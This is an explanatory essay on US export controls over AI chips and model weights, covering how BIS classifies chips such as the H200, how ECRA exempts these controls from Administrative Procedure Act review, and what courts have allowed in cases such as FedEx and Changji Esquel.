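# Export control authority over AI chips and model weights, and how far courts can review it

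## How US export controls on AI work, and what courts normally review

Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury Department administers sanctions, and the Commerce Department licenses most "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's system covers the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. In January 2025, the department tried to extend it to some of the models themselves.

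The department gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of a defense bill. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern controls to 1940, when Congress authorized the President to restrict exports of military equipment. In 1949 Congress set out the purposes that still underlie the system: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security. A 1979 statute lapsed for the last time in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and invoking a separate emergency-powers law. ECRA ended that arrangement and has no expiration date.

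Under ECRA the government may list items, require licenses for them, forbid unlicensed shipments, and take any other necessary step that no other law prohibits. These powers cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the act's aim as restricting exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. Congress also declared in ECRA that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited that passage in January 2025 when it extended its controls on chips and models. Because the act's aims are so broad, a challenger will struggle to show that a given control serves none of them.

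The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify what items need an export license and for which destinations, users and uses.

### One chip's path through the system

Suppose a company in China wants to buy an H200, a data-center chip that Nvidia designs and its suppliers make in Taiwan. BIS has authority over the sale only if the chip is "subject to the EAR". That category covers anything physically in the United States, as well as foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. BIS also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology or software, under its foreign direct product rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has kept the worldwide scope of that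 rule for advanced computing items. An H200 can therefore need an American license even if it never enters the United States.

Next the exporter has to classify the chip. Each item on BIS's Commerce Control List has an export control classification number (ECCN). In 3A090, the number for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for hardware. Whether a chip belongs there depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as follows:

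TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Chipmakers by convention count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why the speed on a datasheet usually includes the doubling already. The bit length is the size of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rule uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

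Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. A footnote in a datasheet from Nvidia (2023) marks this as a speed "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data and so doubles its nominal rate. BIS counts only "dense" operations, without the shortcut, so the figure has to be halved:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense operations per second

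1,979 × 8 bits = a TPP of 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same answer, since the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the top tier, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also in that tier if its "performance density", TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. This covers small, dense chips that a buyer might link together in place of one large chip.

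Whether an export needs a license also depends on its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster reports that since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed a license for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Buyers in those five countries are exempt if they have an American parent company and the exporter files reports. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter also needs a license to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, wherever the company operates. BIS first imposed that requirement in November 2023.

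The exporter must also consider who will use the chip and for what. The government can require a license, or refuse one, solely because the user is military or the chip is for a weapons program.

BIS judges license applications under a published review policy, and which policy applies often decides the outcome. Under a "presumption of denial," the default is refusal. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this policy as an effective ban. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies weigh each application on its facts and may still refuse it.

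H200s bound for China faced a presumption of denial until January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP would be 31,664, above the limit, if calculated from the sparse figure, so the technical note about zeros determines whether the chip gets case-by-case review or a presumption of denial.

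To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. For any given chip, the computing power it sends to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must also describe how the buyer screens its own customers and name remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves, and BIS may revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason". Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so an H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial.

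### Four ways to impose a control

The H200 needs a license because of a *list entry*. BIS describes a kind of item and gives it an ECCN, and the license requirement then applies to anyone who ships that item to a covered destination.

An *end-use rule* depends on what the buyer will do with the item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains a new one for overseas data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The same chip may go to the same country without a license if it will serve other customers and no other control applies. (The document uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, chips. US agencies have used "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since Executive Order 14434.)

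The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the *Entity List*, a list of foreign companies, people and addresses to which exporters may not send specified items without a license. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, generally decides who goes on it. The standard is reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A listed company may ask the committee in writing to remove it. Under the BIS regulation on the list, the answer to that request is the "final agency action", which in most fields of regulation is the point at which a court may review the agency's decision.

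The least visible tool is the *is-informed letter*, a private notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that one company now needs a license for a stated transaction. One legal basis is a paragraph in BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting contrary to the national security* that lets BIS inform persons "individually by specific notice", for example when it sees an unacceptable risk that a shipment is meant to get around the Entity List. BIS need not publish the letter, so a competitor selling a similar product may not know it exists. The recipient has no chance to argue beforehand.

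All four tools can apply to knowledge as well as hardware. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague there, BIS treats this as an export to China. This is called a *deemed export*, meaning a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons. Letting the colleague run a program on an H200 in the same building would not be a deemed export, because a chip is neither technology nor source code.

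*Model weights*, the numbers an AI model learns in training, fit this scheme less easily because they can be copied without a factory and sent abroad as a file. Anyone who has them, along with the model's architecture and enough computing power, can run the model. BIS gave the weights of certain advanced closed models their own ECCN, 4E091, in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the entry in November 2026. However, some export terms for chips still cover weights. If a Chinese buyer of H200s rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass weights trained on those chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

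### What courts ordinarily review

Most federal agencies must follow more procedure than this to make a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, answer the significant ones, and wait at least thirty days before the final rule takes effect, a process lawyers call notice and comment. BIS skipped all of it for the H200 rule, which took effect on the day of publication, and cited section 1762 of ECRA as its authority to do so. It issued the November 2026 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and gives the public sixty days to comment afterward.

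Even without ECRA, BIS could have argued that it was allowed to skip these steps. The APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, and BIS cited that exemption as a second ground in its February 2025 chip rule. The exemption applies only to how an agency makes a rule and does not limit the courts' power to review the rule.

Courts do this review mainly with the "arbitrary and capricious" test. A judge asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem and gave reasons that connect the evidence to the choice, not whether the policy is wise. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court faulted a federal agency for dropping a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had explained why it doubted the seatbelts but never considered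 requiring only airbags. If a rule fails the test, the court can set it aside, and the agency may try again with better reasons. Applied to chips, the test would let Nvidia ask why the ceiling is a TPP of 21,000 and not 15,000 or 30,000, and BIS would need an answer in its records.

To bring such a case, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The plaintiff also needs a law that lets it sue and a way past sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue the government without its consent. The APA provides both the right to sue and the government's consent for people harmed by a final agency action, as long as they do not ask for money damages. The Congressional Research Service doubts that chipmakers would want to challenge the terms of their licenses to sell to China even if they could, because the government could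 refuse the licenses if it lost in court.

In court, the two sides often disagree about what the statute means. Suppose BIS reads the word "technology" in ECRA to cover model weights, and a developer reads it more narrowly. From 1984 until 2024, *Chevron* deference would have required the court to accept BIS's reading if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable, even if the court thought another reading was better. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, on June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to use their independent judgment to find the best reading.

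Courts still give an agency's view some weight after *Loper Bright*, and more if the agency argues it well. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Recent Supreme Court Rulings and Potential Effects on National Security-Focused Executive Agencies*, the Court made no explicit exception for national security. It also left *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) in place. Under *Kisor*, judges defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own regulations when these are truly ambiguous and the reading draws on the agency's expertise. *Kisor* could matter a good deal to BIS because most of the detail of export control law is in the EAR rather than in ECRA.

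### The claim that export controls escape this

A common view is that export controls avoid most of what the last few paragraphs describe. In ECRA, Congress exempted them from the APA's provisions on judicial review and on notice and comment, and judges have long hesitated to second-guess the executive on national security. On this view, a control on AI chips or models would be harder to challenge in court than an AI rule from an ordinary agency.

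That view conflates three questions: whether anyone can sue over an export control, on what grounds, and how much weight the government's own reading of the law gets. A company with no claim under the APA may still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority under ECRA. A judge who agrees to hear that argument then has to decide whether to read ECRA independently, as *Loper Bright* would suggest, or defer to the government's reading because the subject is national security.

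## The law that exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act

The exemption is a single sentence in section 1762 of ECRA, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4821. It excludes "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from most of the APA: sections 551, 553 to 559, and 701 to 706 of title 5. The two exceptions both concern penalties.

The word "functions" covers nearly everything BIS does under ECRA, including writing rules, adding companies to the Entity List, refusing licenses and sending is-informed letters. But the exemption applies only to functions exercised "under this subchapter", so an export restriction that rests on a different statute is not exempt.

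### What a challenger loses

Section 551 contains only definitions. The table shows what the other sections normally provide and compares section 4821 with the APA's older, narrower exception for military and foreign affairs functions.

| APA sections | What they normally provide | Under the APA's foreign affairs exception | Under section 4821 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 553 | Notice of a proposed rule, public comment, and a thirty-day wait before the rule takes effect | Does not apply | Does not apply |
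| 554, 556, 557 | A trial-like hearing inside the agency, where another law calls for one | Do not apply | Apply only to civil penalties |
| 555 | The right to a lawyer, and brief reasons when the agency refuses a request | Applies | Applies only to civil penalties |
| 558 | In most cases, a warning before the agency revokes a license | Applies | Does not apply |
| 701 to 704 | The right to sue over a final agency action, and the government's consent to the suit | Apply | Apply only to anti-boycott penalties |
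| 705, 706 | The court's power to suspend an action during the case, and the standards for judging it | Apply | Apply only to anti-boycott penalties |

Section 706 contains the "arbitrary and capricious" test and also requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Supreme Court relied on that requirement in *Loper Bright*, so the government can argue that the decision does not govern a statute exempt from section 706.

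Congress did not exempt export controls from section 552, so BIS must publish its rules and answer public requests for records. But a competitor or journalist who wants to know why BIS granted a particular license will learn little this way, because ECRA separately keeps the information in license applications confidential.

The APA's own exception, by contrast, applies only "to the extent that" a rule or hearing involves a military or foreign affairs function, so an agency may have to show that its action qualifies. The exception also leaves the right to sue intact. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, finds that courts have narrowed the foreign affairs exception over time and that hundreds of national security cases have involved the APA. In one of them, *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal court in Oregon held that the government's process for contesting a place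 on the No Fly List violated the APA, and the government changed the process.

Without section 4821, BIS could probably still issue many chip rules without taking public comment first, but Nvidia could sue over the finished rule under the APA. The section therefore affects court review more than it affects how BIS writes its rules.

### The exception for civil penalties

Section 4819(c)(2) of title 50 requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to give notice and offer a hearing on the record under sections 554 through 557 of the APA before it imposes a civil penalty for an export violation. According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum fine as of January 2025 was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company that shipped $50 million of chips without a license could owe $100 million. BIS may also revoke the company's licenses or bar it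 from exporting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its enforcement process in *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*. BIS sends a charging letter with the essential facts and the rules it believes the company broke. The company has thirty days to answer and may demand a hearing. Both sides can seek documents from each other and question witnesses under oath, and a reporter or recorder takes down every word. The case is heard by an administrative law judge, an official who conducts hearings inside an agency. Section 4821(b) lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint these judges or borrow them from other agencies.

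In ordinary export cases, the judge only recommends a decision, and the Under Secretary who heads BIS has thirty days to affirm, modify or vacate it.

It is less clear whether the company can then go to court. ECRA's companion statute on foreign boycotts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also enforces, restricts American companies from joining certain boycotts of friendly countries, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Section 4843(c) of that statute gives a company accused of a violation the same kind of hearing and adds that the penalty "shall be subject to judicial review" under the APA. ECRA's own hearing provision, section 4819(c)(2), does not include that clause. Courts often treat a difference like this between neighboring provisions as deliberate, which would mean that a company fined over a chip shipment has no appeal under the APA.

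BIS's regulations do not settle the matter. They define a final decision as one open to collection proceedings or to review in a federal district court "as authorized by law", but they do not identify a law that authorizes the review. A company could refuse to pay a penalty and defend itself when the government sued to collect. It could also bring one of the narrow claims that do not depend on the APA, such as a claim that BIS plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

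Under the penalty exception, a company that BIS accuses of breaking a rule is entitled to a judge, witnesses and a written record, but a company that obeys the rule and is refused a license is entitled to none of these under the APA. A company could not safely break the rule to get a hearing, because a willful violation is a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

If BIS believes a violation is imminent or under way, it can also issue a temporary denial order, which halts a company's exports for up to 180 days without a prior hearing. Section 4821 makes no exception for these orders.

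### What BIS must do instead

In place of public comment, section 4821(c) requires the President to notify the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs before amending the EAR. The notice must explain the "intent and rationale" of the change. The section sets no waiting period, gives the committees no veto and does not require anyone to publish the explanation. Section 4824 requires a yearly report to Congress on how the controls affect national security and American technological leadership. Congress can respond by holding hearings or changing the law, but neither section gives exporters an enforceable right.

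Exporters can still appeal within the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), through a process BIS created by regulation. Under the bureau's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone directly harmed by a BIS action may appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days. The Under Secretary must issue a written decision with reasons, and that decision is final. The original action normally stays in force during the appeal.

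Nvidia could use this route if BIS refused it a license to ship H200s, but not to challenge the H200 rule itself, because the regulation excludes appeals over issuing or amending rules. It also excludes appeals over civil penalties and decisions on whether to take a company off the Entity List. Since section 553 does not apply, BIS could abolish the procedure without asking for public comment.

### From the 1979 act to ECRA

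Congress took the exemption from section 13 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor, which excluded the same sections of the APA in almost the same words. *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Cordell, 1991) traces the idea to the Export Control Act of 1949. Part of the reasoning, which the paper finds in a Senate report from that year, was that foreign policy belongs to the executive and courts lack the expertise to judge it.

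Section 13(b) of the 1979 act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000), declared that Congress intended BIS's predecessor to propose new controls for public comment "to the extent practicable". If a control had to take effect at once, the agency was to take comments afterward and reissue the rule once it had considered them. Exporters could not enforce this statement of intent through the APA. ECRA's counterpart, section 4821, contains no such statement.

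In 1985 Congress gave exporters facing penalties a formal complaint and a hearing before an administrative law judge, but it barred courts from reviewing the Secretary's final order. In 1988 it let exporters appeal that order within fifteen days to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court could set aside factual findings that lacked substantial evidence and legal conclusions that were arbitrary or contrary to law. Congress also allowed a similar appeal against temporary denial orders and raised their maximum length from 60 to 180 days.

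*Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations* (Pinkert and Blanford, 2001) discusses two cases that show how little this sometimes helped. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), an administrative law judge ruled three times that the government had to prove the airline knew it was breaking the rules. The Under Secretary threw out the ruling each time and finally imposed penalties. The D.C. Circuit held that the Under Secretary could overrule the judge on a point of law, and accepted the agency's reading of the statute as "permissible". In *Moller-Butcher* (1994), an exporter under a twenty-year ban asked for a shorter one. The court refused to consider the request because Congress had allowed review only of liability, not of the sanction's severity.

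Even after the amendments, Pinkert and Blanford explain, courts could not review license denials or decisions about whether an item was on the control list and under which number. An exporter could sue to make the Commerce Department decide an overdue application, but the department could respond by denying it.

Exporters got wider access to the courts by accident, when the 1979 act expired. The emergency-powers law that presidents used in its place, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), has no exemption from the APA. The controls rested on it for all but nine months of the 24 years before ECRA. (In November 2000 Congress revived the old act and backdated it to 1994, but it lapsed again the following August.)

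An earlier lapse had already exposed an export decision to court review. In 1984 the Commerce Department refused to let Nuclear Pacific, a maker of radiation-shielding windows, export them to nuclear power plants in India. The company sued, and the department argued that section 13 barred the case. As Cordell recounts, a federal court in Washington State disagreed, because section 13 had expired along with the rest of the act. The judge also rejected the department's argument that export controls were too close to foreign policy for any court to review, since the company was disputing how the department had applied its regulations, not the policy behind them. But the judge promised to defer to policy choices that Congress and the executive had already made.

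In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), the D.C. Circuit reached a similar result for penalties. The Commerce Department had fined Micei, a Macedonian seller of sporting goods and military supplies, $126,000 and suspended its export privileges for five years. It told the company to appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, as the 1979 act provided. The court held that this right of appeal had expired with the act and that the President could not revive it by executive order. It sent the case to a district court, where Micei could seek ordinary review under the APA. The decision offers only limited support for APA review, because the department had not argued that any exception to it applied.

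While the case was pending, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the references to court appeals from its enforcement regulations. BIS explained in *Export Administration Regulations; Technical Amendments* (2010) that only a statute could give courts jurisdiction. It issued this rule without public comment, relying on the APA's exceptions for procedural rules and for cases where comment is unnecessary, and did not claim to be exempt from the act altogether.

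In February 2018, the bill that became ECRA, U.S. Congress' *HR 5040* (2018), provided that export control functions "shall be subject to" the same APA sections that section 4821 now excludes. This was probably not a drafting error, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *H.R. 5040 -- Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018) described the clause the same way in its summary. By June 26, the text in the Congressional Record (2018) read "shall not be subject to". The final law kept the "not" and added the exceptions for penalties. The June text contains no explanation for the change, but the sequence makes it hard to argue that Congress exempted export controls by oversight.

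ECRA therefore left exporters with less access to the courts than they had in 2017, when the APA applied. It also did not restore the right to appeal penalties and temporary denial orders to the D.C. Circuit, which the 1988 amendments had given them.

### Whether the exemption is justified

One reason for the exemption is speed. If BIS proposed a new chip control and took comments for sixty days, buyers in China would have two months to stock up. A lawsuit could later cause the same problem, because section 705 of the APA lets a court suspend a rule while it hears a case, and nobody can recall chips shipped in the meantime.

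Another reason for the exemption is that BIS may act on secret intelligence that it cannot publish or show to the company it is restricting. In *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), which Donohue cites, the Supreme Court called it "intolerable" for judges to overturn executive decisions without seeing the secret information behind them.

Court review could also interfere with diplomacy. The United States often negotiates export controls with allies or bargains over them with rivals, and a court that struck one down could upset an agreement or weaken a threat. Pinkert and Blanford warn that even reviewing whether BIS had classified an item correctly could cause delay and make it harder to adapt to changes in security policy.

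Critics answer that the exemption also protects plain mistakes from court review. Suppose BIS doubled a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by calculating it from the chip's speed on sparse operations, contrary to its own technical note. A court could correct that error without affecting American policy toward China. But under section 4821, the exporter's main recourse is to ask the Under Secretary to correct it, and the Under Secretary's decision is final.

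Cordell argues that the prospect of review would also make officials write clearer rules and keep better records of their reasons. He cites disputes over equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 and over wire-bonders as evidence that the Commerce Department had misapplied the law, but calls this evidence "at least anecdotal". He favors ending the exemption from judicial review and relying on the existing political question doctrine to keep courts out of questions of pure policy. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, addressed procedure and judicial review in export control cases the same year, in its Recommendation 91-2.

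The critics have the stronger argument on secrecy, because judges can examine classified evidence in private, and BIS adopted a regulation in 2020 for submitting it that way. The need for speed is a good reason to skip public comment, but the APA's foreign affairs exception already allows that in many cases. The risk that a judge will suspend a control at a bad moment is harder to dismiss, though Congress could address it by barring courts from suspending controls before a final ruling.

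The House of Representatives tried a compromise in June 1990. Its bill would have barred courts from reviewing discretionary decisions about which goods and technologies belonged on the control list, but let exporters challenge the department's other final actions. The first Bush administration opposed the bill, partly because of its provisions on judicial review. Congress passed the Export Facilitation Act later that year, and President Bush pocket-vetoed it in November.

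## Esquel and FedEx: suing over export controls without that Act

Exporters who cannot sue under the APA can still bring an *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") claim, in which a person harmed by a federal official asks a judge to stop the official from doing something no law authorizes. Courts heard such claims before the APA was enacted in 1946. These claims can also avoid sovereign immunity, because the Supreme Court explained in *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949) that a suit to stop an officer from exceeding his statutory powers is not a suit against the government.

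The leading modern case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Federal labor law barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The Board combined them without a vote and, on appeal, did not dispute that it had exceeded its powers. No statute let the professionals sue at that stage. The Supreme Court allowed the suit anyway, because it would not lightly assume that Congress had created a right that courts could not protect.

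In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit decided two ultra vires challenges to export controls within eleven days. The government won both.

### FedEx and the shipments it did not know about

FedEx carries about 15 million packages a day. ECRA and a BIS regulation, in the same words, forbid anyone to cause, aid or abet an export violation. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), BIS accused FedEx in 2011 of breaking that regulation six times by carrying goods to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China without the required licenses. FedEx paid $370,000 to settle.

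In 2017 BIS alleged 53 more violations, over civil aircraft parts and equipment bound for France and Pakistan. The recipients were a Pakistani nuclear institute and a French company that BIS had linked to Iran's military, and both had been on the Entity List for years. BIS said FedEx's screening software didn't flag a shipment unless the recipient's name exactly matched the name on the list, even when the address was identical. FedEx paid $500,000 and agreed to outside audits.

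In both settlements, FedEx gave up the right to contest them in court. About a year after the second, it sued over BIS's reading of the law instead. BIS applies strict liability to aiding and abetting, so a carrier can owe a civil penalty for an illegal shipment even if it did not know the shipment was illegal. FedEx argued that this reading exceeded BIS's powers under ECRA and violated due process. The district court dismissed both claims, and FedEx appealed only the first.

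The D.C. Circuit hears an ultra vires claim under three conditions:

1. Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review.
2. The plaintiff has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

By the time of the appeal, the government accepted that FedEx met the first two requirements, since ECRA bars only review under the APA. FedEx then argued for a less demanding version of the third. It said that because Congress had left other kinds of review available, a court should ask only whether BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute, using a standard like *Chevron*.

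Judge Patricia Millett, writing for the court, refused. Courts hear ultra vires claims without instruction from Congress, on the presumption that Congress wants its plain limits enforced. That presumption makes sense when a statute flatly forbids what the agency did, but it is much weaker when the parties dispute an ambiguous phrase, because Congress then set no plain limit to enforce. If an arguable misreading were enough, FedEx could bring the same lawsuit that Congress took away. The D.C. Circuit therefore rejects an agency's interpretation in these cases only if it is "utterly unreasonable".

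FedEx's challenge failed by a wide margin. ECRA requires willfulness for criminal penalties and knowledge or intent for some other violations, but its general ban on aiding and abetting mentions no state of mind. Congress also told the Commerce Department to set civil penalties partly by "culpability", which left the department to decide how much a carrier's knowledge should matter. BIS had dropped the word "knowingly" from its regulation in the 1980s, and Congress kept the existing regulations in force in 2018. In *Iran Air*, the court had already upheld strict liability for "causing" a violation, under the more demanding review available in 1993. The court also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned national security.

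FedEx's best argument came from the common law, the judge-made rules that usually form the background to Congress's statutes. In ordinary injury cases, a person who aids a wrongdoer is often liable only if he knew about the wrong. But the court found that states differ on how much knowledge they require, and that a standard summary of the common law took no position on cases where the underlying wrong is a strict-liability one.

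FedEx also suggested that it could avoid this test because an agency that exceeds ECRA is arguably not exercising a function "under" the act, and so is not exempt from the APA. FedEx made this argument in one sentence of a footnote, so the court treated it as forfeited. The judges also thought it merely restated the ultra vires claim, which suggests that they would respond the same way to a fuller version.

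The result is less harsh in practice than it sounds, because under BIS's guidelines officials often respond to an isolated, good-faith mistake with a warning letter or no action. A carrier that wants more protection has to get it from BIS or Congress.

### Esquel and the limits of the Entity List

Changji Esquel Textile runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the US government has found that Chinese authorities imprison Uyghurs and other minorities and subject them to forced labor. In July 2020 BIS added Changji and ten other companies to the Entity List over human rights abuses. It accused Changji of using forced labor, which the company disputes.

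Changji and two affiliates sued the Commerce Department, BIS and four officials, including the chair of the committee that manages the list, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021), they claimed violations of ECRA, BIS's own regulations, the APA and due process. They sought a preliminary injunction to protect them while the case went on, but based that request only on the ultra vires claim. The district court refused. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), holding that the plaintiffs were unlikely to succeed.

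BIS had claimed the power to list human rights abusers since 2012 but first used it in October 2019. One of the groups that filed a brief supporting the government, the Global Labor Justice-International Labor Rights Forum, called Changji's suit the first challenge to that use of the list.

The company had a respectable argument from the text. ECRA tells the Secretary of Commerce to list foreign persons who threaten national security and foreign policy "pursuant to the policy set forth in" one paragraph, which covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appears in a different paragraph, about foreign policy. Changji argued that Congress had named one paragraph and so excluded the others. The government replied that Congress "nowhere prohibited" listing companies that posed other threats, according to a summary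 of its brief by MLex (2022).

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the court, agreed with the government. He relied on ECRA's catch-all clause, which lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the act that no law prohibits. Protecting human rights is one of the act's stated purposes, so listing abusers helps carry it out. Changji's lawyers had also conceded at oral argument that ECRA would probably allow a separate list for human rights abusers, which made it hard for them to explain why the act would forbid using the existing one.

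Changji then turned to the rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes:

- When a law mentions one thing, judges sometimes infer that it excludes others. The court called this a weak guide to an agency's powers, especially in an ultra vires case.
- A specific provision overrides a general one, but only if the two truly conflict. Here the specific provision did not mention human rights and the general one allowed the listing.
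- Judges avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The court found work for both provisions, since one *requires* the Secretary to list certain threats and the other *permits* her to list more.

The company also cited a pending bill that would have added serious human rights abuses to the paragraph on military threats. Katsas answered that the bill would turn a power into a duty, and that judges do not interpret a law based on what a later Congress proposes. In his view, such arguments can settle a close question about a statute's meaning but cannot establish a "clear and mandatory" prohibition.

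Changji also argued that BIS had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, by giving none. This claim failed too. The D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency acts ultra vires merely by breaking its own rules. Even if an agency could do so, the judges would not examine how well BIS had supported or explained its decision, because that would re-create the "arbitrary and capricious" review that Congress had ruled out.

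This last point is a serious problem for AI companies, because BIS would not violate any clear command from Congress if it misapplied its own formula for total processing performance. The catch-all clause also reaches well beyond forced labor. A company that challenges a chip or model control has to find a law that forbids the control, and showing that no provision specifically mentions that kind of control is not enough.

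Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects courts to keep upholding broad Entity List decisions even though *Chevron* has been overruled. She still wants BIS to give listed companies fact-based reasons and to cite the provision of ECRA behind each national security concern.

### The Supreme Court narrows the claim

Until 2025, a challenger might have had a better chance in a court outside Washington. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had allowed Texas and a local landowner to challenge a federal license for a private nuclear waste site as ultra vires, even though the statute let only a "party" to the licensing proceeding seek review and neither was one.

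The US Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an ultra vires claim requires showing that an agency acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition. He thought the challengers had only an ordinary argument about the agency's statutory authority and were presenting it as one. He also compared an ultra vires claim to "a Hail Mary pass", the desperate long throw at the end of a football game, repeating a line that the D.C. Circuit had quoted in both export cases. The three dissenters would have let the challengers sue as parties but did not adopt the Fifth Circuit's ultra vires theory.

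The Court added that the claim is unavailable where a statute already offers adequate judicial review or forecloses all other judicial review. An internal appeal to the Under Secretary should not count as judicial review. But the government might argue that a company facing a civil penalty has adequate review if it can defend itself when the government sues to collect. Congress could also make the claim unavailable by barring all judicial review of export controls, not just review under the APA.

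### Constitutional claims

When Congress has limited judicial review, courts are more willing to hear constitutional claims than other claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a man fired by the CIA could not challenge the firing under the APA but could argue that it violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred constitutional claims. ECRA's exemption does not mention constitutional claims, so a plaintiff can argue that courts may still hear them.

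A company that gets into court can still lose on the merits. The district court rejected FedEx's due process claim because the judge asked only whether strict liability was a rational way to protect national security. On appeal, FedEx argued that the court should read the regulation narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, because carriers need fair notice of what is illegal. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the regulation was public and that BIS had already charged FedEx under it twice.

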